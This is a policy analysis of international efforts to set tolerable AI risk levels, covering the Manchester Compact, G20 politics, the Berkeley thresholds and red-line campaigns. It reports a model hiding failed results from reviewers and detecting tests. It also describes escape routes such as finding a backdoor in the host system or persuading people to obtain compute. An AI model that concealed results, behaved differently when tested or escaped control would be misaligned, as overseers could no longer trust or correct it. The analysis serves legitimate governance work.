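The French hosts had broadened the agenda to include access to AI, jobs, competition and energy use. Vice President JD Vance warned the meeting against paralyzing the technology with regulation, and the United States declined to sign (Stan, 2026, *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern*). Britain also refused, but for nearly the opposite reason, complaining that the text offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

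India chose "impact" as the theme of the next summit and emphasized spreading the benefits of AI to poorer countries. Leading developers made new voluntary commitments there to share statistics on how people use AI and to test models in more languages, but they did not return to the question of intolerable risk.

A month before New Delhi, Jackson and colleagues had concluded that no "single authoritative and universally accepted set of thresholds" existed to fulfill the goal set in Seoul, and the New Delhi declaration did not supply one. In November 2026 a committee of British members of Parliament, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, identified ten gaps in the oversight of AI in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The first is headed "Define the harms and acceptable risks". Thirty months after the Seoul summit, which Britain had co-hosted, these legislators still regarded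 the question of which risks are acceptable as open.

### The letter behind the Manchester Compact

Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, presented the compact to a parliamentary committee on November 30. The day before, he had received a letter from the directors of the AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced models. The government published the letter as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

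The letter is mainly about companies using AI to build the next generation of AI. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the letter cites Anthropic's estimate that AI led 26% of the company's research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. The directors warned that if this continues, development could speed up just as people become less able to monitor the systems doing the work. They knew of no way to ensure that a model consistently acts as its developers intend, and had no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

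Their main conclusion was that the abilities of AI systems "could advance faster" than people's capacity to supervise and control them, and that significant harm might follow. They held this view but "remain highly uncertain", according to the extracts in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This is a serious warning from people who test these models for a living, but it is not an estimate of risk. "Could" is compatible with a chance of 2% or of 60%, so a government could not compare the warning with a ceiling even if one existed.

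The institute's tests also show why an estimate would be hard to produce. According to Faisal, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra hid failed results from reviewers and, in 85% of runs, suspected that someone was examining it. Tests will underestimate the risk from a model that behaves better when it suspects it is being tested.

### Whether the four guardrails set a level of risk

Burnham hopes to secure agreement on the compact during Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out the compact's core principle, that humans always keep control of AI systems, and four guardrails concerning control, transparency, independent checks and beneficial use.

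The guardrail on control requires that AI does what people want, and that they can tell when it is going wrong and step in. Taken literally, it allows no loss of control at all, which makes it closer to a red line than to a risk threshold. But by the institute's own account no developer can guarantee this today, so a literal reading would prohibit the current frontier models. Any workable version has to state how reliable control must be. Suppose that a model follows its instructions 99.9% of the time and carries out a million tasks a day:

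0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 failures per day

Most of these failures would be trivial. Negotiators would need to separate them from the dangerous ones and decide how rare the dangerous ones have to be. That would set a tolerable level of risk, even if they called it something else.

The transparency guardrail would require developers to be open about what they know and to report incidents quickly. It does not set a level of risk, but it could produce the data needed to set one. It is also less precise than the government's domestic plans. The same announcement describes a bill that would require essential services to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours, while the guardrail does not define an AI incident or set a deadline for reporting one.

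Another guardrail would let independent experts check that developers are managing the risks. Without a common threshold, the obvious standard for them to check against is the company's own safety framework, and a company with a lax framework could then pass an honest inspection more easily than a company with a strict one. The regional agencies that monitor air traffic, by contrast, compare their estimates with a target that the airlines did not choose.

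The remaining guardrail combines the aim of public confidence that AI is a force for good with a demand to keep it "out of the hands of bad actors". That demand covers cybercrime as well as the chemical and biological weapons in the Seoul passage, but it is less specific about which abilities matter. It, too, sounds absolute. A strict version would prevent developers from publishing the weights (the numbers that make a model work) of any dangerous model, because they cannot control who downloads them. Under a looser version, states would again have to decide how much misuse to tolerate.

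So none of the four sets a level of risk. They correspond to other gaps the parliamentary committee had listed twelve days earlier, including the lack of independent verification and mandatory incident reporting. The first gap on the committee's list, the lack of a definition of the harms and acceptable risks, remains.

The details may come from the AI Security Institute, which is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 leaders meet in Miami on December 14 and 15. Its plans in October were modest. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (AI Security Institute, 2026) proposed working with companies on technical practices that could later inform formal standards, and said the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements". Such standards could define an incident, or specify how developers should test the barriers that keep a model contained. That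 would be real progress, like the aviation rules for evacuation equipment. But governments would still have to decide how much risk of catastrophe the public should bear, because a committee of engineers can't decide that for them.

### The obstacles to a G20 agreement

G20 leaders are not due to meet under the British presidency until November 2027, and Burnham has acknowledged that the world cannot wait that long. The G20 also works by consensus and cannot compel its members.

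The United States has been the most openly reluctant. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that President Trump has called warnings that AI threatens human existence a "HOAX", although Burnham pointed out that Trump has accepted some of the risks. *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) notes that in September Trump wanted AI left "exactly where it is", which separated him even from China's president, Xi Jinping.

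That month the United States hosted G20 ministers in North Carolina and, as Stan reports, pressed them not to create any new institution to govern AI. Canada had signaled that it would argue for more weight on public trust and safety. According to IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026), all members then endorsed the "Carolina principles", which recommend using existing sector rules where appropriate and adding regulation only for novel problems. Gökkoyun (2026) reported for Turkey's state news agency, in *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı*, that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, stressed that adopting the principles did not mean harmonizing laws or standardizing regulators. A shared risk threshold would require some legal harmonization and some standardization of regulators.

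China also endorsed the ministers' statement, but its vice minister of commerce, Jiang Chenghua, told the meeting that the United Nations should be the main channel for setting AI standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Burnham presents Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations on all sides. In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, an article for the think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) supports the attempt but thinks both the United States and China must take part.

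Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek summary of reporting by Politico, describes divisions within the British government and a very tight timetable. It adds that Burnham's model is Gordon Brown, the last British leader to chair the G20, who used it to strengthen financial regulation after the 2008 crash. Brown's example is encouraging about what the G20 can do, but he was negotiating when every government already knew its losses, whereas Burnham wants agreement before a disaster happens.

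### The lowest common denominator

The standard objection to setting a risk level by international consensus is that the least willing state decides the text. Suppose the strictest ceilings on the yearly risk of human extinction that three states would sign are one in a million, one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. Only the last is loose enough for all three to sign. The two stricter states may reject it as dangerously lax, leaving negotiators with no agreement or with wording vague enough for everyone to accept.

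The Carolina principles fit this pattern, since a member that wanted no new institutions got a text without any. Consensus favors members that want less text, and on AI regulation that has been the United States. It can't dictate to the G20, though. A month later, several trade ministers rejected its proposals on industrial overcapacity, and only Mexico and Argentina supported its statement on goods made with forced labor, according to The Straits Times' *US ‘severely disappointed’ in lack of G20 consensus on overproduction* (2026).

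The summits are more ambiguous evidence. The only promise about thresholds came from the smallest of the three groups and disappeared as the number of signatories grew, as the objection would lead one to expect. But it may also have disappeared because France and India chose different themes for their summits, and because the United States changed government three weeks before Paris. The ministers who signed in Seoul mostly represented allied states that had volunteered to work on the problem, and they still had no thresholds by their deadline, so unwilling states cannot be the whole explanation. No one knew how to set thresholds, and the ministers had not assigned anyone to work it out.

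Nuclear power provides a clearer test because the unwilling states were responding to a specific text. After the Fukushima accident of 2011, Switzerland proposed an amendment to the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which leaves radiation limits to each country. The amendment would have required new power plants to be designed to prevent accidents and, if one happened, to avoid releases that contaminate the surrounding land for a long time. Countries would also have had to apply these aims when deciding on improvements to existing plants. The United States, among others, opposed the amendment, arguing that ratification would take years and leave countries under different rules. The cost of refitting old reactors was also at issue.

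The parties met in Vienna in February 2015 and concluded that they could not reach consensus on the amendment. Instead, they unanimously adopted the Vienna Declaration on Nuclear Safety, which is not legally binding. The declaration kept most of the Swiss aim for new plants. For existing plants, it called for regular safety reviews and "reasonably practicable" improvements, a phrase that leaves a government considerable room to decide that an improvement costs too much. The parties also agreed to report to one another on how they were applying the declaration.

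Dropping the consensus rule would not have solved the problem. If consensus fails, the convention allows two-thirds of the parties to adopt an amendment, but it then applies only to countries that ratify it, and only after three-quarters have done so. The opponents could have refused to ratify, and their agreement mattered because they operated many of the reactors. The agreement of the United States and China matters for AI for the same reason, since most frontier developers are there.

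### Replies to the objection

One reply is that willing states can go ahead in a smaller group, as the European Union did on nuclear safety. In July 2014, seven months before the Vienna conference produced its weak global text, the EU adopted a directive that made a similar objective binding on its members, who operated more than a quarter of the world's reactors.

Smaller groups of countries are also forming on AI. In September 2026, Australia joined a call by 22 countries for mandatory checks of models before release, independent evaluation and the sharing of data on serious incidents. *Австралия присоединилась к призыву 22 стран ввести международные меры безопасности для ИИ* (Darth Sahara, 2026) reports that the countries have not yet set common rules or penalties. A coalition without the United States and China would directly regulate few frontier developers, but it could require models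 to meet a threshold before they are sold in its markets, much as countries can refuse aircraft certified below the international minimum. This would have less effect on dangerous models that companies use only internally.

A group that includes only one of the two powers, the United States or China, would cover more developers but might deepen the division between them. In June, the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a US-led coalition to set AI rules (PYMNTS, *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules*, 2026). *Draft US Letter Tells 35 Partners to Pick an AI Coalition* (Diarra, 2026) reports that by August American officials had drafted but not yet sent a letter telling 35 partner countries to choose the American coalition over WAICO, a new Chinese-led body. If the two blocs set separate limits, each could justify a loose limit by pointing to the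 other bloc.

Another reply is that a weak agreement can serve as a starting point that states strengthen later. The limit on public radiation exposure fell from 5 millisieverts a year to 1 as evidence accumulated, and the reporting that countries accepted in Vienna gives critics a regular occasion to ask for more. This approach works if there is time, but nearly four years passed between Fukushima and the Vienna Declaration, and in a shorter period since the Seoul statement, frontier models have gone from chatbots to agents that do a growing share of AI research. States also cannot wait for proof that a limit on extinction risk was too loose. An AI agreement of this kind would need to include from the start a revision date and a trigger for review, such as a model crossing an agreed capability threshold.

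Defenders of a common minimum also point out that it leaves every state free to be stricter. A country that tightens its arsenic limit for drinking water protects its own people, but stricter national rules are a poor defence against risks that cross borders. Negotiations can even delay national rules. Britain is free to legislate now, yet the government intends to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). A deadlock at the G20 may therefore delay British law.

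The most promising reply is that the risk a state will accept may depend on what other states do, whereas the objection assumes it is fixed. A government may tolerate a high risk only because it expects its rival to do the same. If two states' developers each create a one-in-1,000 yearly risk of extinction, the total is about one in 500. If one state alone cuts its share to one in 100,000, the total is still about one in 1,000 and its companies fall behind. If both do it, the total drops to about one in 50,000 and neither loses ground to the other. A state that would never adopt the strict limit alone might therefore agree to it if its rival did too. Each would need to verify the other's compliance, and nobody yet knows how to measure a one-in-100,000 risk from an AI system.

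## Thresholds recommended by researchers and civil society

Most experts who advise governments recommend limits on what a model can do, because nobody can yet reliably estimate small probabilities of an AI catastrophe. Many also want those limits to be based on an agreed level of risk. They disagree about where to set the limits and what to compare a new model with.

### From a level of risk to a limit on capabilities

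Koessler and colleagues first proposed deriving capability thresholds from risk thresholds in 2024. The first step is to decide how much risk is tolerable, and the second is to work out which capabilities would push risk above that level. Decisions about particular models would then rest mainly on tests of those capabilities. Risk estimates would inform these decisions but not determine them alone, and could be given more weight as estimation methods improve.

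Suppose that regulators will tolerate an extra 0.1% yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack, and that one group attempts such an attack every five years, or 0.2 attempts per year. The most that AI may add to an attempt's chance of success is then:

0.001 ÷ 0.2 = 0.005, or half a percentage point

Testers would look for the capabilities that give an attacker this much help, and the threshold would go just below them. Its accuracy depends on the guess about how often groups attempt an attack. If they make two attempts a year, the same capability adds ten times as much risk as estimated. But experts can debate that guess once, in public, instead of leaving each company to make it privately before a launch.

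*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos and colleagues, 2025) later turned this scheme into a procedure. A company states its tolerance as a probability and severity of harm, pairs each warning sign in a model with a required strength of safeguards, and stops if the safeguards fall short. In December 2025, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* and its companion, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, began to supply the missing estimates, for scenarios such as a ransomware attack on a small business.

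Companies have mostly skipped the first step, which is to set a risk tolerance. None of the twelve policies that Stelling and colleagues reviewed documents a process for doing so, and ten of the twelve scored 10% or less on monitoring dangers outside the model, such as attackers' skill. Ziosi and colleagues criticize capability thresholds in general for not accounting for these outside dangers. If the number of capable attackers doubles, an unchanged threshold allows about twice the risk.

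### The Berkeley thresholds

Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, published some of the most detailed recommendations in February 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour et al., 2025) addresses both companies and governments. It recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety where data are scarce.

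Their main principle is to leave a margin of safety by setting thresholds at a "substantial" increase in danger, before the increase becomes severe. Some thresholds should apply regardless of a model's safeguards, because users can get around almost all of them or remove them by retraining the model. Evaluators should also consider models in combination, since a model with knowledge of pathogens is more dangerous when used alongside one that is good at planning. A small but detectable increase in danger should lead to more testing but should not count as intolerable, since that would give developers a reason not to look for it.

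The recommendations cover eight categories of risk:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- model autonomy, meaning the loss of human oversight
- persuasion and manipulation
- deception
- toxic content, including sexual images of children
- discrimination
- socioeconomic disruption

An earlier draft covered only malicious use. The researchers added harms that build up slowly, such as large-scale discrimination and job losses, in response to workshop feedback. This makes the list more complete but probably harder for states to adopt as a whole, because governments that agree about engineered epidemics may still disagree about how many lost jobs are intolerable.

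**Biological and other weapons.** A model crosses this threshold if it helps someone plan and carry out an attack substantially more than the internet, scientific literature and technical manuals do. The researchers suggest measuring this with "human uplift" studies, in which one group plans a fictitious attack using only the internet, another group also uses the model, and experts grade the plans.

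A model poses an intolerable risk if it raises the estimated chance of a successful attack by at least 25 percentage points at any relevant stage. The same 25-point threshold applies when experts grade a plan's accuracy or completeness. When a test compares participants with experts, the model crosses the threshold if it closes half the gap between a non-expert and an expert and the improvement is at least ten points.

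The Berkeley researchers used these studies because they found no reliable estimate of how often such attacks would happen. Even for laboratory accidents, a well-known estimate that a leak might cause a pandemic once every 560 to 13,000 years relied on assumptions that other experts heavily disputed. The 25-point figure matches an early-warning level that Anthropic was using for the accuracy of attack plans. Anthropic's more serious level applied once a non-expert could perform like an expert, which the researchers thought was too late.

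A study with few participants can leave doubt about whether a model exceeds the threshold. For example, a study might find an average improvement of 18 points, with a plausible range from 8 to 28. The model would pass if regulators judge it by the average but fail if they judge it by the top of the range. Raman and colleagues describe both rules and say that a range overlapping the threshold should lead to a larger study.

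A threshold of 25 points could also permit a great deal of risk. With the 0.2 attempts per year assumed earlier, a model that added just under 25 points to the success of a whole attack would add almost:

0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, or 5% per year

This 5% is fifty times the 0.1% in the earlier example. It is not a forecast, because real attempts may be much rarer and a good written plan is a long way from a successful attack. But the researchers based the 25 points on company practice and their own judgment, not on a stated level of risk. They acknowledge that their thresholds would ideally come with an explicit risk tolerance and estimates of likelihood.

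A model crosses the cyberattack threshold if it has enough expertise and ingenuity to help create new or highly sophisticated attacks, changes attackers' methods faster than defenders can adapt, or exposes targets that attackers previously left alone. The researchers suggest setting a firm limit earlier for weapons than for hacking, because patching software is usually quicker and cheaper than physically defending against a pathogen.

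OpenAI's Astra, which can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems, appears to meet the first of these conditions. It is much harder to tell whether attackers are now outpacing defenders. The threshold is too vague to meet Raman and colleagues' own standard, which is that independent evaluators with the same resources should reach the same verdict.

**Deception.** No model should be able to substantially and persistently deceive its evaluators about its abilities or safety. This is difficult to test directly, so the researchers offer a rough substitute. Unless there is strong evidence that a model is aligned (that it reliably pursues what its developers intend), it should not be able to tell a test from real use at least 60% of the time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. A developer whose model reaches 60% should stop scaling it up and distrust its other test results.

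The British finding that Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of test runs suggests that a leading model may already be over this threshold. It doesn't prove it, because a model that always suspected a test would be right in every test run but would score only 50% on an even mix of tests and real use. The researchers point out that a deceptive model could also deliberately answer such questions at random.

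They want regulators to set the level of intolerable risk and developers to prove that they stay below it. They think tolerance varies between countries, partly because a rich country could withstand infrastructure damage that would be catastrophic for a poor one. A negotiated limit based on what the richest states can withstand may therefore be too loose for everyone else.

### A plan for the Paris summit

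*AI risk thresholds*, by the European think tank Centre for Future Generations, focused on how states could reach an agreement. It proposed four steps for the governments attending the Paris summit. First, they would agree that common international thresholds are necessary, and each would commit to helping develop them. Second, they would adopt interim thresholds and revise them regularly. Third, they would agree on definitions of terms such as "frontier AI" and "control". Fourth, each country would commit to creating a national regulator by the end of 2025 to apply the international standards and check compliance.

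The interim thresholds would combine an upper limit on training compute with three dangerous capabilities: helping to synthesize biological agents, self-replicating, and altering and improving the model's own code. CFG did not specify the compute limit. Experts would later replace the capability descriptions with numbers where possible. CFG argued against waiting because imperfect thresholds protect the public better than none. It noted that radiology and food safety also rely on expert consensus where experimental data are scarce.

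States would set the thresholds together, with advice from AI safety institutes, companies, academics and civil society. The summit series would be responsible for revising them at first, and perhaps a permanent international body later. National regulators would apply the standards in their own way. They could also accept one another's decisions, so a model that one competent regulator had declared low-risk could enter other markets without a second review.

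This division of labor follows the practice Behrens and Özcan found in nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation, where public bodies define acceptable risk and companies must prove they meet the standard. Without such a standard, two leading AI developers had different rules in October 2024 for much the same danger. If a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic's policy was to halt both development and deployment, while OpenAI's was to halt only deployment.

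The plan depended heavily on the summits, and governments did not take it up in Paris. The order of its steps is also a weakness, because states that adopt a threshold for self-replication before defining the term may later find that they agreed to different things. The interim thresholds, like those planned in Seoul, would not have settled how much residual risk is tolerable.

### What 166 experts said

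The OECD and researchers at GovAI and the University of Oxford tested how widely experts share these views. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, invited 379 people to take part in September and October 2024, and 166 of them (43.8%) did. Most of the invitations went to the OECD's network of AI policy experts, and the rest went to AI researchers outside it. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The published results are mostly averages:

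| Statement | Average score |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be the same or compatible across countries | 1.14 |
| **Who should set them** | |
| Panels that include governments, companies, academics, civil society and affected people | 1.08 |
| Governments and companies together | −0.03 |
| Governments alone | −0.42 |
| Companies alone | −1.43 |
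| **What form they should take** | |
| Capability thresholds | 1.13 |
| Risk thresholds | 1.07 |
| Red lines | 1.01 |
| Compute thresholds | 0.28 |

Experts rejected the present arrangement but did not want governments to take over alone. They also wanted advice from intergovernmental organizations (1.19), and less from the general public (0.66).

Participants supported numerical thresholds less strongly than thresholds in general. The statement that thresholds should be numbers, or at least ranges of numbers, averaged 0.62, and 32.2% of participants were neutral about it, more than for any other statement. A single threshold for unacceptable risk scored −0.67, while separate risk thresholds for different harms, such as deaths and economic damage, scored 1.22. An agreement built on one worldwide number would therefore conflict with what most of these experts seem to want.

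The results partly support Koessler and colleagues' proposed approach. Participants agreed that risk thresholds should inform deployment decisions (1.22). The average response to a strict rule against deploying models above the threshold was 0.00, which could mean indifference or an even split. Participants only mildly supported using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds (0.56). People in the private sector were about neutral (−0.08) on a similar statement, that capability thresholds should be based on risk thresholds, while everyone else was mildly in favor (0.70). This difference matters because companies currently write the capability thresholds.

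Schuett and colleagues urge caution in interpreting the results. The survey did not ask whether thresholds are a suitable tool at all, which may have made them seem desirable. About 61% of the participants who gave a location lived in the United States, Britain or France, so their support for international thresholds is weak evidence of what China would accept. The answers also predate two years of rapid progress. None of the 98 statements proposed a level of risk, so the experts could all agree that a threshold should exist and still disagree widely about where to set it.

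### What to compare a new model with

Every Berkeley-style threshold measures an increase in risk, so it needs a baseline. The usual argument for counting only marginal risk is that regulators should judge a model by the difference it makes. Criminals broke into computers long before language models existed, and a rule that attributed all cybercrime to a new model would ban it however little it contributed. Koessler and colleagues prefer marginal risk for dangers like this, where AI worsens an existing problem. They add that the increase should be measured as an absolute amount rather than a percentage, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks would kill far more people than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

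Marginal risk is also generally easier to measure than total risk, as GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* notes. An uplift study can compare people with and without access to a model, which doesn't require knowing how many terrorists there are. The argument for using marginal risk is particularly strong for models whose weights anyone can download. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) argues that such a model adds very little risk if it only helps people do what they can already do cheaply with other tools. Blocking it would then deprive users of a free model and prevent hardly any harm.

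Marginal risk is difficult to assess because the baseline keeps changing. Developers may compare a new model with human performance, the technology of 2023, their own previous model or a competitor's, and the choice can determine whether the model passes. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* found that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

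Suppose that the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack is 0.1% without AI, and that a new model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the risk from everything already available. Developers then release twenty models one after another, and each adds 0.09 points:

0.1% + (20 × 0.09%) = 1.9% per year

Every model passes, yet the total risk rises to nineteen times its starting level. If regulators had measured each increase from the original 0.1%, the second model would have failed, because the first two models together add 0.18 percentage points.

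Total risk can also be high while each developer's marginal risk looks small. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that with three to ten frontier developers, the marginal risk from one of them should be only three to ten times lower than the total. A commenter objected with a case of three developers, each with an independent 80% chance of causing disaster. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of them, it is 1 − 0.2², or 96%. Each developer could accurately report a marginal risk of 3.2 percentage points while disaster was almost certain.

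Some companies' policies include comparisons with competitors. In the versions that Stelling and colleagues reviewed, both OpenAI and Anthropic could consider rivals' practices when judging their own safeguards. Under its policy, Anthropic "might decide to lower" its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's contribution to the risk would be small. Meta promised to stop development only for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so the promise might not cover a model that only matched a rival's dangerous one.

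GovAI points out that when a company relaxes its safeguards after a rival does, total risk stays the same only under certain conditions. Accidents such as harmful medical advice tend to increase with the number of users, whatever other companies do. One company's decision could also lead several others to weaken their safeguards at once. Koessler and colleagues also saw a danger in counting competitors' unreleased models, since each company could then justify recklessness by expecting it from the others.

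A similar-looking rule for European railways and other transport systems, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be at least as safe overall as existing ones. The rule works better in transport because a new train usually replaces an old one. A new AI model often adds to the models already in use, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights. For this reason, Raman and colleagues accept comparisons with internet searches but warn that comparing each new model only with other available models would be a "slippery slope".

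A fixed baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stops the gradual rise, but once a dangerous ability is freely available everywhere, a careful company's model could fail the test even though blocking it would protect nobody. Regulators could address this by judging individual models on their marginal risk and setting a separate ceiling on total risk. Someone would then have to divide that total among developers in different countries, which no single company or government can do.

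## The Global Call for AI Red Lines and the choice between prohibitions and probabilities

A red line avoids the problem of baselines by prohibiting something outright, whatever its benefits and however little a single model adds to the danger. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people and 70 organizations urged governments to agree on such prohibitions for AI by the end of 2026. Less than four weeks remain, and governments have not done so. Even if they had, inspectors would miss some breaches, so a prohibition, like a numerical limit, leaves some risk.

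### The text and its signatories

Maria Ressa, a journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on September 22, 2025. According to the campaign's press release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), three organizations ran it: the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA); The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit; and the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

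The signatories warn of engineered pandemics, mass manipulation, mass unemployment and a loss of human control. They want red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms", but they don't specify any. The organizers leave that to scientists and diplomats, and offer examples on the website of the Global Call for AI Red Lines. These would prohibit:

- giving AI systems the authority to launch nuclear weapons
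- using weapons that kill people without meaningful human control
- social scoring and mass surveillance
- deploying AI systems that pass themselves off as human
- generating sexual images of children, or manipulating minors
- manipulating large populations with superhuman powers of persuasion
- releasing, without controls, hacking agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure
- deploying systems that help people develop weapons of mass destruction
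- building systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without human authorization
- building systems that people cannot shut down at once if they lose control

Some of these, such as the ban on undisclosed chatbots, have little to do with catastrophic risk. The breadth probably helped the campaign attract human rights and child-safety groups as well as AI researchers. By mid-2026, more than 300 individuals and 90 organizations had signed the Call. Signatories include the prominent AI scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Z.ai, the Chinese developer that accepted the Seoul commitments as Zhipu.ai. The Call is open to individuals and organizations, so no state has signed it.

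The organizers expect enforcement to work at several levels. A treaty would harmonize the rules so that companies could not escape them by moving to another country. National regulators would license advanced systems, audit them and impose severe penalties. An international body modeled on the IAEA would write common audit procedures and check compliance independently.

The text calls for an agreement by the end of 2026, but its organizers set a more modest timetable. States would endorse a first set of red lines at the New Delhi summit in February and define them at a UN dialogue in Geneva in July. By December, either the UN General Assembly would invite treaty negotiations or a group of willing states would start them. Even if every step had succeeded, 2026 would have produced only a list of red lines and the start of negotiations, and enforcement would still have been years away.

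### The scientists' red lines of 2024

Several of the examples resemble an earlier list by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between leading AI scientists from China and the West. The group first met in Britain in 2023. In Beijing in March 2024 it agreed on five red lines, which appear in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024). No AI system should:

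- have the ability to replicate or upgrade itself unless people expressly approve and take part
- act to "unduly" increase its own power and influence
- substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction
- be able to carry out, by itself, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm
- be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines

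The last item protects the rest, because a model that can hide its abilities makes tests for them worthless.

Small differences in wording change what a red line prohibits. The scientists' line on cyberattacks concerns what a system is able to do, so OpenAI's Astra, which can hack unaided, would probably breach it even without attacking anyone. The Global Call's example prohibits only the uncontrolled release of such a system, so OpenAI could build Astra and offer it to selected customers.

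The scientists proposed that developers should have to show that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or ability. A country would keep its access to world markets only if an international audit found that its regulations met the common standard.

The day after agreeing on the list, the group presented it to senior Chinese officials, who expressed enthusiasm, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. This is mildly encouraging, but it does not commit the officials to anything.

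### Where the Call stands in December 2026

The organizers' timetable failed at its first step, because the New Delhi declaration contained no thresholds. Before the Geneva dialogue in July, the UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group whose top priority was capacity-building (helping countries develop and use AI). Most other groups put safety first. The campaign may have persuaded a broad public more than it persuaded the governments that would have to sign an agreement.

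The red lines campaign gained some official support in September 2026. The UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for international red lines, as Stanciuc reported in *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (2026). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission published a call for mandatory testing. They also suggested a new international body that would set standards, verify compliance and convene states when AI capabilities cross agreed thresholds. This resembles the verification body that the campaign wants, except that crossing a threshold would lead to a meeting and not necessarily to a ban. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not sign, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

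On November 9, French President Emmanuel Macron presented another declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. Stanciuc reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) that the companies promised shutdown mechanisms and outside testing but accepted no shared limits on risk. A promise to build shutdown mechanisms is weaker than a ban on systems without them, and CeSIA complained that the declaration lacked force.

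Two weeks later, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, gave states a year to develop a framework for managing AI risk, Xinhua reported in *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The framework would then be due in November 2027, almost a year after the Call's deadline.

### Uses, behaviors and capabilities

The campaign sorts its examples into uses and behaviors, but its "behaviors" include both a system's actions and its capabilities. Inspectors would need different evidence for each.

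**Uses.** Whether a state has given AI control of its nuclear weapons depends on its chain of command. The model may be ordinary, so testing it would not reveal whether it had been given that control. The evidence would have to come from inspections, spies or whistleblowers, and no nuclear power is likely to show foreign inspectors how it launches its missiles. The United States and China agreed in 2024 that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither can easily check whether the other complies.

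It is also unclear how much human involvement is enough. An officer who has 90 seconds to approve a machine's recommendation is only formally in control. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) summarizes a December 2025 meeting in London where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed red lines. Participants expected governments and companies to cite national security and to claim that superficial human oversight satisfies a prohibition. Civilian uses are easier to detect because a system such as social scoring affects millions of people, some of whom will complain.

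**Behaviors.** Unauthorized self-replication can leave traces. A developer might notice a large file leaving its network, and a cloud provider might find a program running that no customer ordered. Testers can also try to provoke the behavior in a sealed environment before release. The London participants suggested requiring computing providers to keep logs, and monitoring the reasoning that models write out before they act. They also warned that a capable model might find a backdoor in the system that hosts it, or persuade a person to obtain computing power for it. Monitoring after release may detect the copying only once it has happened, and someone then has to find every copy.

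A model breaches a capability red line if it could substantially help someone build a biological weapon, even if nobody ever asks it to. The main evidence of a breach comes from tests and uplift studies. These can show that a capability exists but can't rule it out, because testers may ask the wrong questions, the model may conceal the capability, or users may later connect the model to better tools.

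Regulators also have to decide how much help an AI system may give an attacker. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too imprecise to enforce consistently. They expect uplift to become harder to measure as AI spreads into ordinary work, because few attacks will be made without AI to serve as a baseline.

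A capability ban acts earliest, before anyone has misused the model, but it also blocks the most legitimate work. Perhaps for this reason, companies rarely adopt one. The campaign cites an OpenAI policy as an example of a red line already in force. Under that policy, OpenAI halts development of models with critical hacking ability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Because development can then resume, the policy is a capability threshold rather than a prohibition that applies whatever the benefits.

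### How prohibitions compare with risk ceilings

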